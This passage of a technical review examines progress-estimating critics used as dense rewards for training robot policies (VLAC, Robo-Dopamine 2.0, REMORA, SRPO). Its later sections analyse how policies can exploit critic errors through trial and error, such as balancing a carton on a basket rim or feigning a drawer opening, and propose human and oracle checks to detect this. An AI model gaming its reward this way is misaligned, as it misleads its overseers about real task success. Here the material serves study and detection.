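*Tev* (2026), which trains software agents, keeps the final potential so that GRPO can rank failed rollouts. A rollout that passes the final test receives $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on progress, and a failed one receives at most $\lambda$. Keeping the final potential changes the objective. With $\lambda=1$, a policy that always stops at 90% progress averages a reward of 0.9, which is more than the 0.8 averaged by a policy that succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise makes no progress.

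Giving each step its own advantage preserves the shaping signal but loses the guarantee. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives an example with two actions and potentials of 0, 1 and 0. The rewards are +1 and −1, which sum to zero, but the update can still change the policy because it treats the two actions differently.

Normalization can magnify this effect. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies language-model agents whose GRPO software pools the rewards of all steps in a group, up to about 200 values, and divides by their standard deviation. If every rollout fails, this division turns shaping rewards of only a few thousandths into advantages with a magnitude of around 1. The shaping can therefore dominate the update even though it barely changes any rollout's total reward.

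### Rewarding only new highs

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a *running maximum*, the highest progress score so far in the rollout. The policy earns a reward only when a new score exceeds this maximum, and the reward equals the increase. Moving an object back and forth therefore earns nothing after the first time.

Their robots search for and pick up objects in simulated houses. A language model divides each instruction into subgoals, using the simulator's description of the rooms and objects. Amazon's vision-language model Nova Pro then compares the previous and current camera images with the subgoals and outputs a progress score from 0 to 1.

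With a running maximum, one false high score prevents later rewards. If Nova Pro mistakes another object for the target and outputs 0.9, the policy gets a large undeserved reward, then none for real progress until the score exceeds 0.9. Ordinary scatter also pushes the maximum upward. If a robot stands still at 20% progress and its scores have an independent scatter of 5 points, the maximum after 100 scores averages about 33%. The maximum also never falls, so the policy isn't penalized for dropping an object.

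Yong and colleagues remove isolated peaks after each rollout. For each score, their algorithm finds the median of the neighboring scores on both sides. If the score exceeds that median by more than a threshold, the algorithm replaces it with zero. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of subtasks, so a jump of exactly one subtask is still allowed. The algorithm then computes the running maximum from the remaining scores.

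The table applies this to a task with four subtasks, a threshold of 0.25 and up to two neighbors on each side.

| Score | Median of neighbors | Score after pruning | Reward without pruning | Reward with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
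| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Without pruning, the mistaken score of 0.9 produces a reward of 0.8, and the later progress produces no reward. With pruning, the rewards go to the steps where progress actually rose, and they sum to 0.5.

Pruning works only on brief errors. With two neighbors on each side, four false scores of 0.9 in a row would remain, because some of them would have mostly false scores as neighbors. The algorithm also does not remove false peaks smaller than the threshold, which is half the task when there are only two subtasks. A sudden real gain at the end of a rollout can look the same as a false peak, since no later scores confirm it.

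Yong and colleagues use these rewards only for the first 200,000 steps, to train the value network. The policy then trains for 20 to 50 million steps on the simulator's success reward and a bonus for confident actions, without further calls to Nova Pro. This limits the cost of those calls and the harm from false scores, but it requires a reliable success signal. Their ablations test this initial training as a whole and don't isolate the effect of pruning.

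### Adding history and failures to the critic

The original Robo-Dopamine critic can't always identify the stage of a task from a pair of before-and-after images. For example, if a robot inserts the same block four times, the images from each insertion look nearly identical. Robo-Dopamine 2.0 adds *history panels*, which are grids of up to nine smaller images from earlier in the rollout. One panel shows what happened before the pair, and another can show what happened between the two images.

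Xu and colleagues also give failures negative progress values. A normal state has a value between 0 and 1, and a failed state at the same point in the task has the negative of that value. For example, a gripper carrying the carton at 75% progress has a value of 0.75, and an empty gripper at that point has −0.75. Changes that don't affect the task, such as a different background, leave the value at 0.75. Because the scale runs from −1 to 1, the hop from 0.75 to −0.75 is −1.5/1.75, or about −0.86, and the hop for a full recovery is about +0.86.

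Real failures are scarce, so Xu and colleagues use an image generator to edit frames from successful videos. Some edits show the wrong object in the gripper, an empty grasp, an object the gripper fails to release, or a replaced target. These failures are more varied than those in reversed videos. Other edits add occlusions, distractors or color changes and keep the original progress value. The robot's pose stays the same in every edit, so the edits don't show the critic how an arm moves after it loses an object.

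The negative scale gives later failures worse scores. A failure at 90% has a value of −0.9, while one at 10% has a value of −0.1. Xu and colleagues describe these values as a training coordinate, not as literal completion percentages. But if GRPO keeps the final potential, a policy that fails late could receive a lower reward than one that fails immediately.

During a rollout, the critic again makes three comparisons, with the initial, previous and goal images. The algorithm treats the state as a failure or not depending on the sign of the initial-image score, so a small error in that score near zero can greatly change the progress estimate. Suppose the previous estimate is 0.05, the critic sees no change since the previous image, and the goal-image score is −0.9. If the initial-image score is +0.02, the algorithm converts the goal-image score to 10% progress, and the three estimates average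 0.06. If the initial-image score is −0.02, it converts the same goal-image score to −80%, and the average falls to −0.26.

### How much does the history help?

Xu and colleagues tested how well the new critic ordered frames from videos with altered appearances but unchanged task states. Its VOC was 0.906 without history panels and 0.958 with them. Across all five test categories, its average VOC rose from 0.967 to 0.986. The same trained model produced both sets of results, so the improvement comes from the panels.

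But the 0.958 doesn't measure accuracy during online training, because the test was easier than an actual rollout. Its panels came from the original successful video, matched to the same moments as the altered images, so the critic could see unaltered images from the same execution. During a rollout, a robot has only the history of its current attempt, including any mistakes and visual disturbances.

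An 8-billion-parameter version of the earlier critic scored 0.939 on the altered videos without panels, better than the new critic's 0.906, so the new critic's advantage in this test depends on the panels.

Xu and colleagues did use real rollout history when they trained physical robots on the repeated-insertion task. With critics that had not trained on the edited images, the robot completed 67 of 80 insertions with history and 46 without it. This is more direct evidence that history lets a critic tell repeated stages apart, although it comes from one training run per version.

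The critic also correctly classified 96.1% of attempts as successes, partial successes or failures, compared with 92.8% for the earlier critic, apparently in the same test. It still makes some errors near completion. In one example of a robot opening a drawer, its progress estimate reached the maximum before the task was finished, which could trigger an early stop.

### Tracking several possible progress levels

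REMORA handles ambiguous images by predicting a probability for each of 201 progress values from 0 to 1, rather than a single value. For the bottle that might be at either 30% or 60%, it can give both values a high probability instead of averaging them.

Wang and colleagues' REMORA then chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate. If that estimate was 31%, REMORA chooses a peak at 30% even if one at 60% is slightly more probable. This prevents the estimate from jumping back and forth as the two probabilities change. The estimate can still fall after a mistake, once the old peak disappears.

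REMORA also stores eight memory vectors for each camera and updates them with every new image. A learned gate controls how much of the old memory to keep. On parcel handling, the average error was 1.10 percentage points with this memory, compared with 1.14 for the best version that used four selected frames instead.

Peak selection made a larger difference, but only on one of the two tasks. The comparison used the same trained model and replaced peak selection with the median of the predicted distribution.

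| Task | Error with the median | Error with peak selection | Test episodes with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel handling | 1.09 points | 1.10 points | 1 of 196 |
| Bottle scanning | 6.04 points | 3.31 points | 25 of 120 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that peak selection matters most when mistakes make the stage ambiguous. On bottle scanning, REMORA also had a lower average error than SARM, an earlier stage-based model (3.31 points versus 3.47). But SARM ordered the frames better (rank correlation of 0.978 versus 0.959). GRPO uses relative scores, so lower average error doesn't necessarily make REMORA the better source of reward.

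Choosing the nearest peak can also preserve an earlier error. If REMORA's estimate is wrongly at 60%, it stays near 60% for as long as the distribution has a peak there. The training labels also make setbacks gradual, because during a robot's mistake the target falls no faster than it was rising before. If progress was rising by 0.1 points per frame, a 60-frame mistake lowers the target by at most 6 points, even if the robot dropped the bottle. People must mark both the stages and the mistakes to create these labels. Wang and colleagues haven't yet trained a policy on REMORA's scores.

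### Costs and remaining errors

| Method | Error it reduces | Delay or extra computation | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-reference fusion | Drift and errors specific to one reference | Three critic calls per step instead of one | Errors shared by all three comparisons |
| Consistency weight | Updates based on conflicting estimates | No calls beyond those for fusion | False agreement, and missed progress early in the task |
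| Potential-based shaping | Incentives to linger at high progress | A progress estimate at every step | False task rewards |
| Running maximum with pruning | Repeated rewards and brief false highs | Waits for later scores | Long-lasting false highs, and no penalty for setbacks |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | Confusion between repeated stages, and missed failures | Three calls per step, two of them with added history images | Misleading history and errors near completion |
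| REMORA | Averaging or jumping between possible stages | One prediction per frame, plus stage and mistake labels for each task | Staying with the wrong stage |

How much computation fusion adds depends on how often the algorithm checks progress. At EVOLVE-VLA's 32 checks per rollout, fusion would need 96 critic calls instead of 32. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that slow critic inference can delay online training. History panels add computation to most of those calls, and more images don't always help. Xu and colleagues got their best ordering with one or two panels between the compared images, and larger inputs often lowered the score.

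Some of these methods could improve the final reward without making the stopping decision safer. GRPO waits until a rollout ends, so pruning could use the whole sequence of scores without adding delay. A stopping rule has to act during the rollout, and a centered window of nine scores would make it wait for four more checks, or one-eighth of a rollout with 32 checks. REMORA and the fused estimates need no later images, so they could inform the stopping decision immediately, but a falsely high score that they miss could still end the attempt.

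## How well do the trained policies perform, and do they exploit the critic's errors?

VLAC, Robo-Dopamine and Robo-Dopamine 2.0 have supplied rewards for training on physical robots. The trained policies have high reported success rates, but the type of human help differed, and only Robo-Dopamine 2.0 had a success signal besides the critic.

| Critic and setting | Online practice | Separate success signal | Reported result |
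|---|---|---|---|
| VLAC, four physical tasks | Up to 200 episodes | None | About 30% to about 90% |
| Robo-Dopamine, eight physical tasks | About 150 rollouts | None; the critic's own score at 0.95 or above | 95.2% |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, repeated physical insertion | 200 episodes | A reward for each insertion | 71 of 80 insertions |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, three RoboTwin tasks | 300 training epochs | The simulator's success reward | 86.8% |

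### VLAC on four kitchen tasks

Zhai and colleagues trained a robot arm with one front camera to scoop rice into a cooker, unfold a mat, move a bowl from a tray to a plate, and sweep trash into a can. They first trained the policy by imitation on nearly 100 trajectories that people recorded by steering the arm. They then trained it with PPO, using VLAC for both the reward at each step and the signal to stop.

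Each success rate comes from only ten trials, so a policy that succeeds in nine of them could have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Pooling the four tasks gives a more precise estimate. With VLAC's rewards and no further human help, the final policies succeeded in 35 of 40 trials, compared with roughly 12 of 40 at the start. This gain of nearly 60 percentage points has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

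Zhai and colleagues also tested three kinds of human help. In "return and explore", an operator resets the arm and objects to positions where the policy often fails. In "human-guided exploration", the operator demonstrates movements the policy can't find by itself. In "demonstration replay", the policy keeps imitating a stored set of human demonstrations between its own attempts.

| Task | No extra help | Return and explore | Human-guided exploration | Demonstration replay |
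|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep trash | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move bowl | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Unfold mat | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Transfer rice | 100% | 80% | 100% | 70% |

The paper describes all three kinds of help as better than the baseline on every task, but two did worse on the rice task. It also gives an average of 95% for return and explore, although the four figures average 90%. Human-guided exploration had the most successes, 39 of 40, but its lead of four over the baseline is less than two standard errors.

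The help may have mattered more for the speed and stability of training. Zhai and colleagues report that it improved sample efficiency by about 50%. They also saw policies deteriorate quickly after a run of unsuccessful exploration, sometimes beyond recovery. Even with VLAC's dense rewards, the policies evidently still needed occasional successes.

Increasing the group from two robots to eight shortened training and reduced the total number of episodes. On the bowl task, two robots needed 325 episodes each to reach 80% success (650 in total), four needed 147 each (588), and eight needed 64 each (512). A single robot needed about as many episodes as each robot in the group of four, so its total was the lowest. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the single robot's unchanging background, which is easier to learn. The result of 90% success within 200 episodes may therefore depend on a stable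 scene.

These experiments show that the whole system works, but they don't isolate the value of VLAC's rewards. Every version used the same critic, and none used a person's success labels in its place. The policy had also benefited from VLAC's training before practice began. In a separate imitation test with an 8-billion-parameter policy on five tasks, average success was 75% with progress training and 16% without it. Learning to judge progress apparently helped the policy recognize which stage of the task it had reached.

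### Robo-Dopamine's 150 rollouts

The single demonstration in Robo-Dopamine's headline result is for the critic. The policy gets a separate 20 to 30 demonstrations before practice starts. During practice, a person intervenes to correct unsafe actions, and the policy imitates those corrections along with the demonstrations. Tan and colleagues used this procedure on eight tasks, including folding a towel, capping a pen and inserting a block onto four pegs with millimeter precision.

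According to the abstract, success rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 rollouts, or roughly an hour of robot time. But the rollout count in the results table is the number needed to reach 80% of the final success rate. For a final rate of 95.2%, that means about 76% success after 150 rollouts, and the remaining 19 points may have taken longer.

With a sparse reward, the final success rate was 68.0%, and the policy took 183 rollouts to reach 80% of that rate. Both versions build on the same reinforcement learning method, ConRFT, so the 27-point gap is good evidence that the dense reward helps on physical robots. But Robo-Dopamine's critic also detects when a task is complete. If the sparse reward came from a different success detector, the gap also reflects that difference.

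In simulation, the dense reward sped up training but barely changed final success. Training took 395 rollouts with it and 560 without it, by the same measure, and final success was 81.0% and 79.9%. When a policy already succeeds fairly often, most of its improvement can come from an accurate success signal.

The comparison with imitation is less clear. Tan and colleagues report that a policy trained to imitate 50 demonstrations averaged 9.8% over the eight physical tasks. In their generalization test, the imitation policy succeeded in 7, 5 and 8 of 20 trials on three of those tasks under the original conditions. Even if it failed every trial on the other five, its average would be 12.5%, so the two tables must come from different policies or different trials.

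The trained policies still performed well in the generalization test, succeeding in 58 of 60 trials under the original conditions and between 49 and 51 of 60 when the objects, layout or background changed. In another demonstration, a person moved the target board while the arm was approaching it. The arm missed, the critic's progress estimate fell sharply, and the policy repositioned the block and completed the insertion.

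### When only the critic changes

Comparisons between complete systems can't establish whether a better critic produces a better policy, because the robots, demonstrations and training algorithms also differ. One of Tan and colleagues' ablations provides more direct evidence. They trained policies on three physical tasks, with and without fine-tuning the critic on a single demonstration. The success rate was 85.0% with the fine-tuned critic and 63.2% with the original, which sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalized good ones.

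In the most informative test, Xu and colleagues varied whether Robo-Dopamine 2.0's critic was trained on edited images of failures and whether it had access to the rollout's history, and they kept the rest of the setup the same. Two robot arms practiced inserting the block four times in a row per trial. The simulated policies practiced placing a cup, placing a container on a plate, and handing over a block.

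| Critic | Insertions out of 80 | Trials with all four insertions | RoboTwin success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 46 | 7 of 20 | 72.2% |
| History only | 67 | 13 of 20 | 75.1% |
| Edited images only | 50 | 9 of 20 | 80.6% |
| Both | 71 | 15 of 20 | 86.8% |
| No critic, task reward only | 48 | 8 of 20 | 85.8% |

The best critic produced much better policies than the worst. On complete trials, the gap between 15 and 7 out of 20 is nearly three standard errors. Each version had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

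History helped more with repeated insertions, while training on edited images helped more in simulation. History added 21 insertions to the weakest critic's total but only 2.9 points in simulation. Training on edited images added 4 insertions and 8.4 points in simulation. Repeated insertions need a critic that can tell the second from the third, which is probably less important when the robot only has to put a cup in place.

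A weak critic may add nothing to a good task reward. Robots rewarded only for each insertion completed 48 of 80 after 300 episodes, about the same as the 46 completed after 200 episodes with the weakest critic. In simulation, policies trained with the success reward alone reached 85.8% after 1,000 epochs. After 300 epochs, those trained with the best critic slightly exceeded that, while those trained with the weakest were 13.6 points below it. The critic's main benefit in simulation was again faster training, though comparing runs of equal length would measure it more directly.

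The size of the gain would be hard to predict from a frame-ordering test, since an average over many videos can hide an error that the policy encounters in every attempt. Adding history raised the critic's average VOC by only 0.02, but with edited-image training it raised insertions from 50 to 71.

### SRPO's three progress rewards

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of measuring progress, all using the simulator's true success signal. A successful rollout always receives a reward of 1. A failed one receives a smaller reward based on how closely its video resembles the successful rollouts in the same training batch.

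To measure this resemblance, they convert each video into a vector with V-JEPA 2, a video model that learned by predicting the content of hidden parts of clips. They group similar successes into clusters, since a task may have several good solutions, and find the distance $d_i$ from each failure to the nearest cluster center. The reward for a failure is then

$$R_i = 0.8\,\phi\!\left(-\frac{d_i-\bar d}{\sigma_d}\right)$$

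Here $\bar d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the failures' distances, and $\phi$ is a sigmoid, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, but according to the text, smaller distances earn larger rewards.) A failure at the mean distance earns a reward of 0.4, and every failure earns less than 0.8.

V-JEPA 2 gave a better result than either of the two alternatives that replaced it. When the reward compared the pixels of individual frames, the policy learned slowly. When the reward used ImageBind, a general-purpose model that represents images, sound and text in a shared space, the policy learned quickly at first and then stopped improving at around 85% success.

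| Progress measure | Correlation with time in successes | Separation of successes and failures (JS divergence) | Training result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.125 | 0.548 | Slow |
| ImageBind | 0.957 | 0.408 | Leveled off near 85% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.998 | 0.572 | Best |

The correlation ranks the three measures in the same order as the training results do, but the separation score puts pixels ahead of ImageBind. The high correlations are also partly a result of the test's design. For a successful video, the test compares the opening frames with the whole of the same video, then adds frames one at a time, so the partial video naturally comes to resemble the complete one. Fei and colleagues also selected successes that advanced steadily, without drops or retries.

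Another SRPO test replaced the policy's own successes with 50 fixed expert trajectories per task. Training was slower and performance leveled off lower, although both versions used the same V-JEPA 2 model. The fixed examples became less useful as the policy found its own solutions. Using the policy's own successes avoids this problem but requires some successes, so SRPO helps less when a policy always fails.

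SRPO averaged 99.2% on LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for SimpleVLA-RL, which uses the success signal alone. The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. It also isn't evidence that a progress critic can replace the oracle, because SRPO still needs the oracle to identify successes. Fei and colleagues trained their physical-robot policies only on stored data, so those policies couldn't learn to exploit errors in the reward through trial and error.

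### How training finds the critic's errors

A policy can learn to exploit the critic's errors through trial and error, without any knowledge of how the critic works. Its actions vary randomly between attempts, and some happen to produce images that the critic scores too highly. Training makes those actions more common, so later attempts produce more images like these, some of which may receive even higher false scores.

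Suppose one rollout in 100 leaves the carton balanced on the rim of the basket, and the critic scores that slightly above everything else the policy does. About 8% of groups of eight will contain such a rollout. If the other seven rollouts all have the same score, GRPO gives the one with the balanced carton an advantage of +2.65, however small the difference in score. Clipping and a KL penalty limit each update, but the next group is still more likely to include the same mistake.

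Once every rollout ends with the carton on the rim, the scores are nearly equal and the useful advantages disappear. Training then won't move the policy away from that behavior until a random variation scores higher. A rollout that completes the task won't change the behavior if the critic scores it lower.

The longer a policy trains, the more likely it is to find such an error. A behavior that occurs in 1% of episodes would appear about twice in 200 episodes, but more than 500 times in the roughly 53,800 rollouts that, according to Jin and Zhang, EVOLVE-VLA needs to reach 90% on LIBERO-Long. A short experiment on a physical robot that shows no obvious exploitation is therefore only weak evidence that the critic would withstand longer training.

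The critic's errors are most dangerous when the policy can trigger them through its own movements. *RoboReward* gives the example of a top grade for a drawer that stayed closed. If the critic made that mistake consistently, the policy could easily exploit it by reaching for the handle and pulling its gripper back without opening the drawer.

A reliable success signal limits this problem. Under SRPO's formula, a bad progress estimate can rank failures in the wrong order, but it can't rank a failure above a success. The weight of 0.8 also worked better than 1.0, at which a failure could receive almost as much reward as a success. EVOLVE-VLA and VLAC's physical-robot training lack this protection because the critic's score determines the reward for both successes and failures.

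TT-VLA updates the policy during a single attempt, so the policy has less time to drift toward a false high score, but there are no other rollouts to compare the attempt with. If a reflection makes a useless movement look like progress, the update makes that movement more likely during the same attempt, before a final success label is available to prevent it.

### EVOLVE-VLA's disagreements with the simulator

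Bai and colleagues describe two kinds of disagreement between VLAC and the simulator. In one, the scene looks nearly complete and VLAC gives it a high progress score, but the simulator counts the attempt as a failure. In the other, the simulator counts the attempt as a success, although the task isn't complete as the instruction would ordinarily be understood.

The first kind can be a real error by the critic. If the carton is still hanging above the basket, a person would also judge the task unfinished. But the simulator's rule may also be too strict. LIBERO's success rules use object positions and contacts, so a carton that is plainly in the basket could fail by a small margin. The second kind can be a fault in the rule, for instance if it counts the carton as inside the basket's boundary while the gripper is still holding it.

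A person who watches the attempt and knows the instruction can help separate these cases.

| Critic | Simulator | Person | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Failure | Unfinished | The critic's score is too high |
| Complete | Failure | Complete | The simulator's rule is too strict |
| Unfinished | Success | Unfinished | The simulator's rule is too loose |
| Unfinished | Success | Complete | The critic missed a success |

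Only the first row can be exploitation of the critic, and a single example isn't enough to establish it, because the policy may have made the same mistake just as often before training. It is exploitation if training made the mistake more common because the critic rewarded it. The third row can also involve exploitation, but there a policy trained on the oracle reward would be exploiting the simulator's rule.

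People may also disagree about what the instruction requires. The RoboTwin policy that pushed a can beside the pot instead of lifting it met the simulator's success condition. Whether this was a clever solution or a shortcut depends on whether lifting was part of the task. Someone has to specify the intended outcome before more accurate scores can settle the question.

These disagreements affect the reported success rates. EVOLVE-VLA's policy is trained on VLAC's standard but tested on the simulator's rule. A policy trained on the oracle learns the exact rule used in the test, which gives it an advantage unrelated to semantic completion. That advantage might explain a few percentage points, but probably not a gap as large as 37.1% versus 91.7% from the same starting policy.

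The simulator's results also limit how often the policy could have exploited the critic's errors. EVOLVE-VLA's best policy succeeded in 94.4% of its LIBERO-Long attempts, so by the simulator's standard, at most 5.6% were failures that the critic wrongly rewarded. Exploitation could have been much more common in the test without demonstrations, where 79.2% of attempts still failed after training. Comparing VLAC's scores for those failures before and after training would show whether the policy was getting closer to the goal or only learning to look as if it was.

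### Checks against true outcomes

If a policy were exploiting the critic's errors, the gap between the critic's scores and the true results would grow during training. Suppose that early in training the critic accepts 60 of 100 rollouts and people accept 58. Later, the critic accepts 90 of 100 and people accept 70. The success rate as judged by people has risen by 12 points, while the critic's acceptance rate has risen by 30. If the later 20-point gap comes from 22 false acceptances and 2 missed successes, its standard error is about 4.5 points, so 100 labels are enough to detect it.

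The people labeling the rollouts should see both accepted and rejected ones, but not the critic's scores. Checking only accepted rollouts would reveal false positives but not the successes the critic missed. The rollouts should also come from the current policy, since the policy's behavior changes during training.

Zhai and colleagues define success on their four tasks in physical terms, such as transferring the rice without spilling any, but they don't specify whether a person or VLAC judged the ten trials in the final test. The rise to about 90% is good evidence against widespread exploitation if a person judged them, but if VLAC did, the policy may have partly learned to produce scenes that VLAC accepts.

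Early stopping requires an extra check because nobody can observe what would have happened next. In a random share of the attempts that the critic would stop, the robot could instead continue until the time limit. Labelers could then judge the scene both at the proposed stopping point and at the end. Their labels would distinguish correct stops from those that interrupted an unfinished task, and show how often the arm undoes a completed task when it keeps moving.

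In a simulator, the oracle can check every training rollout with almost no extra computation, and its results can be kept out of the reward. Plotting the oracle's results and the critic's over time would show when they start to diverge, and the rollouts from that point would be the best ones for a person to inspect.
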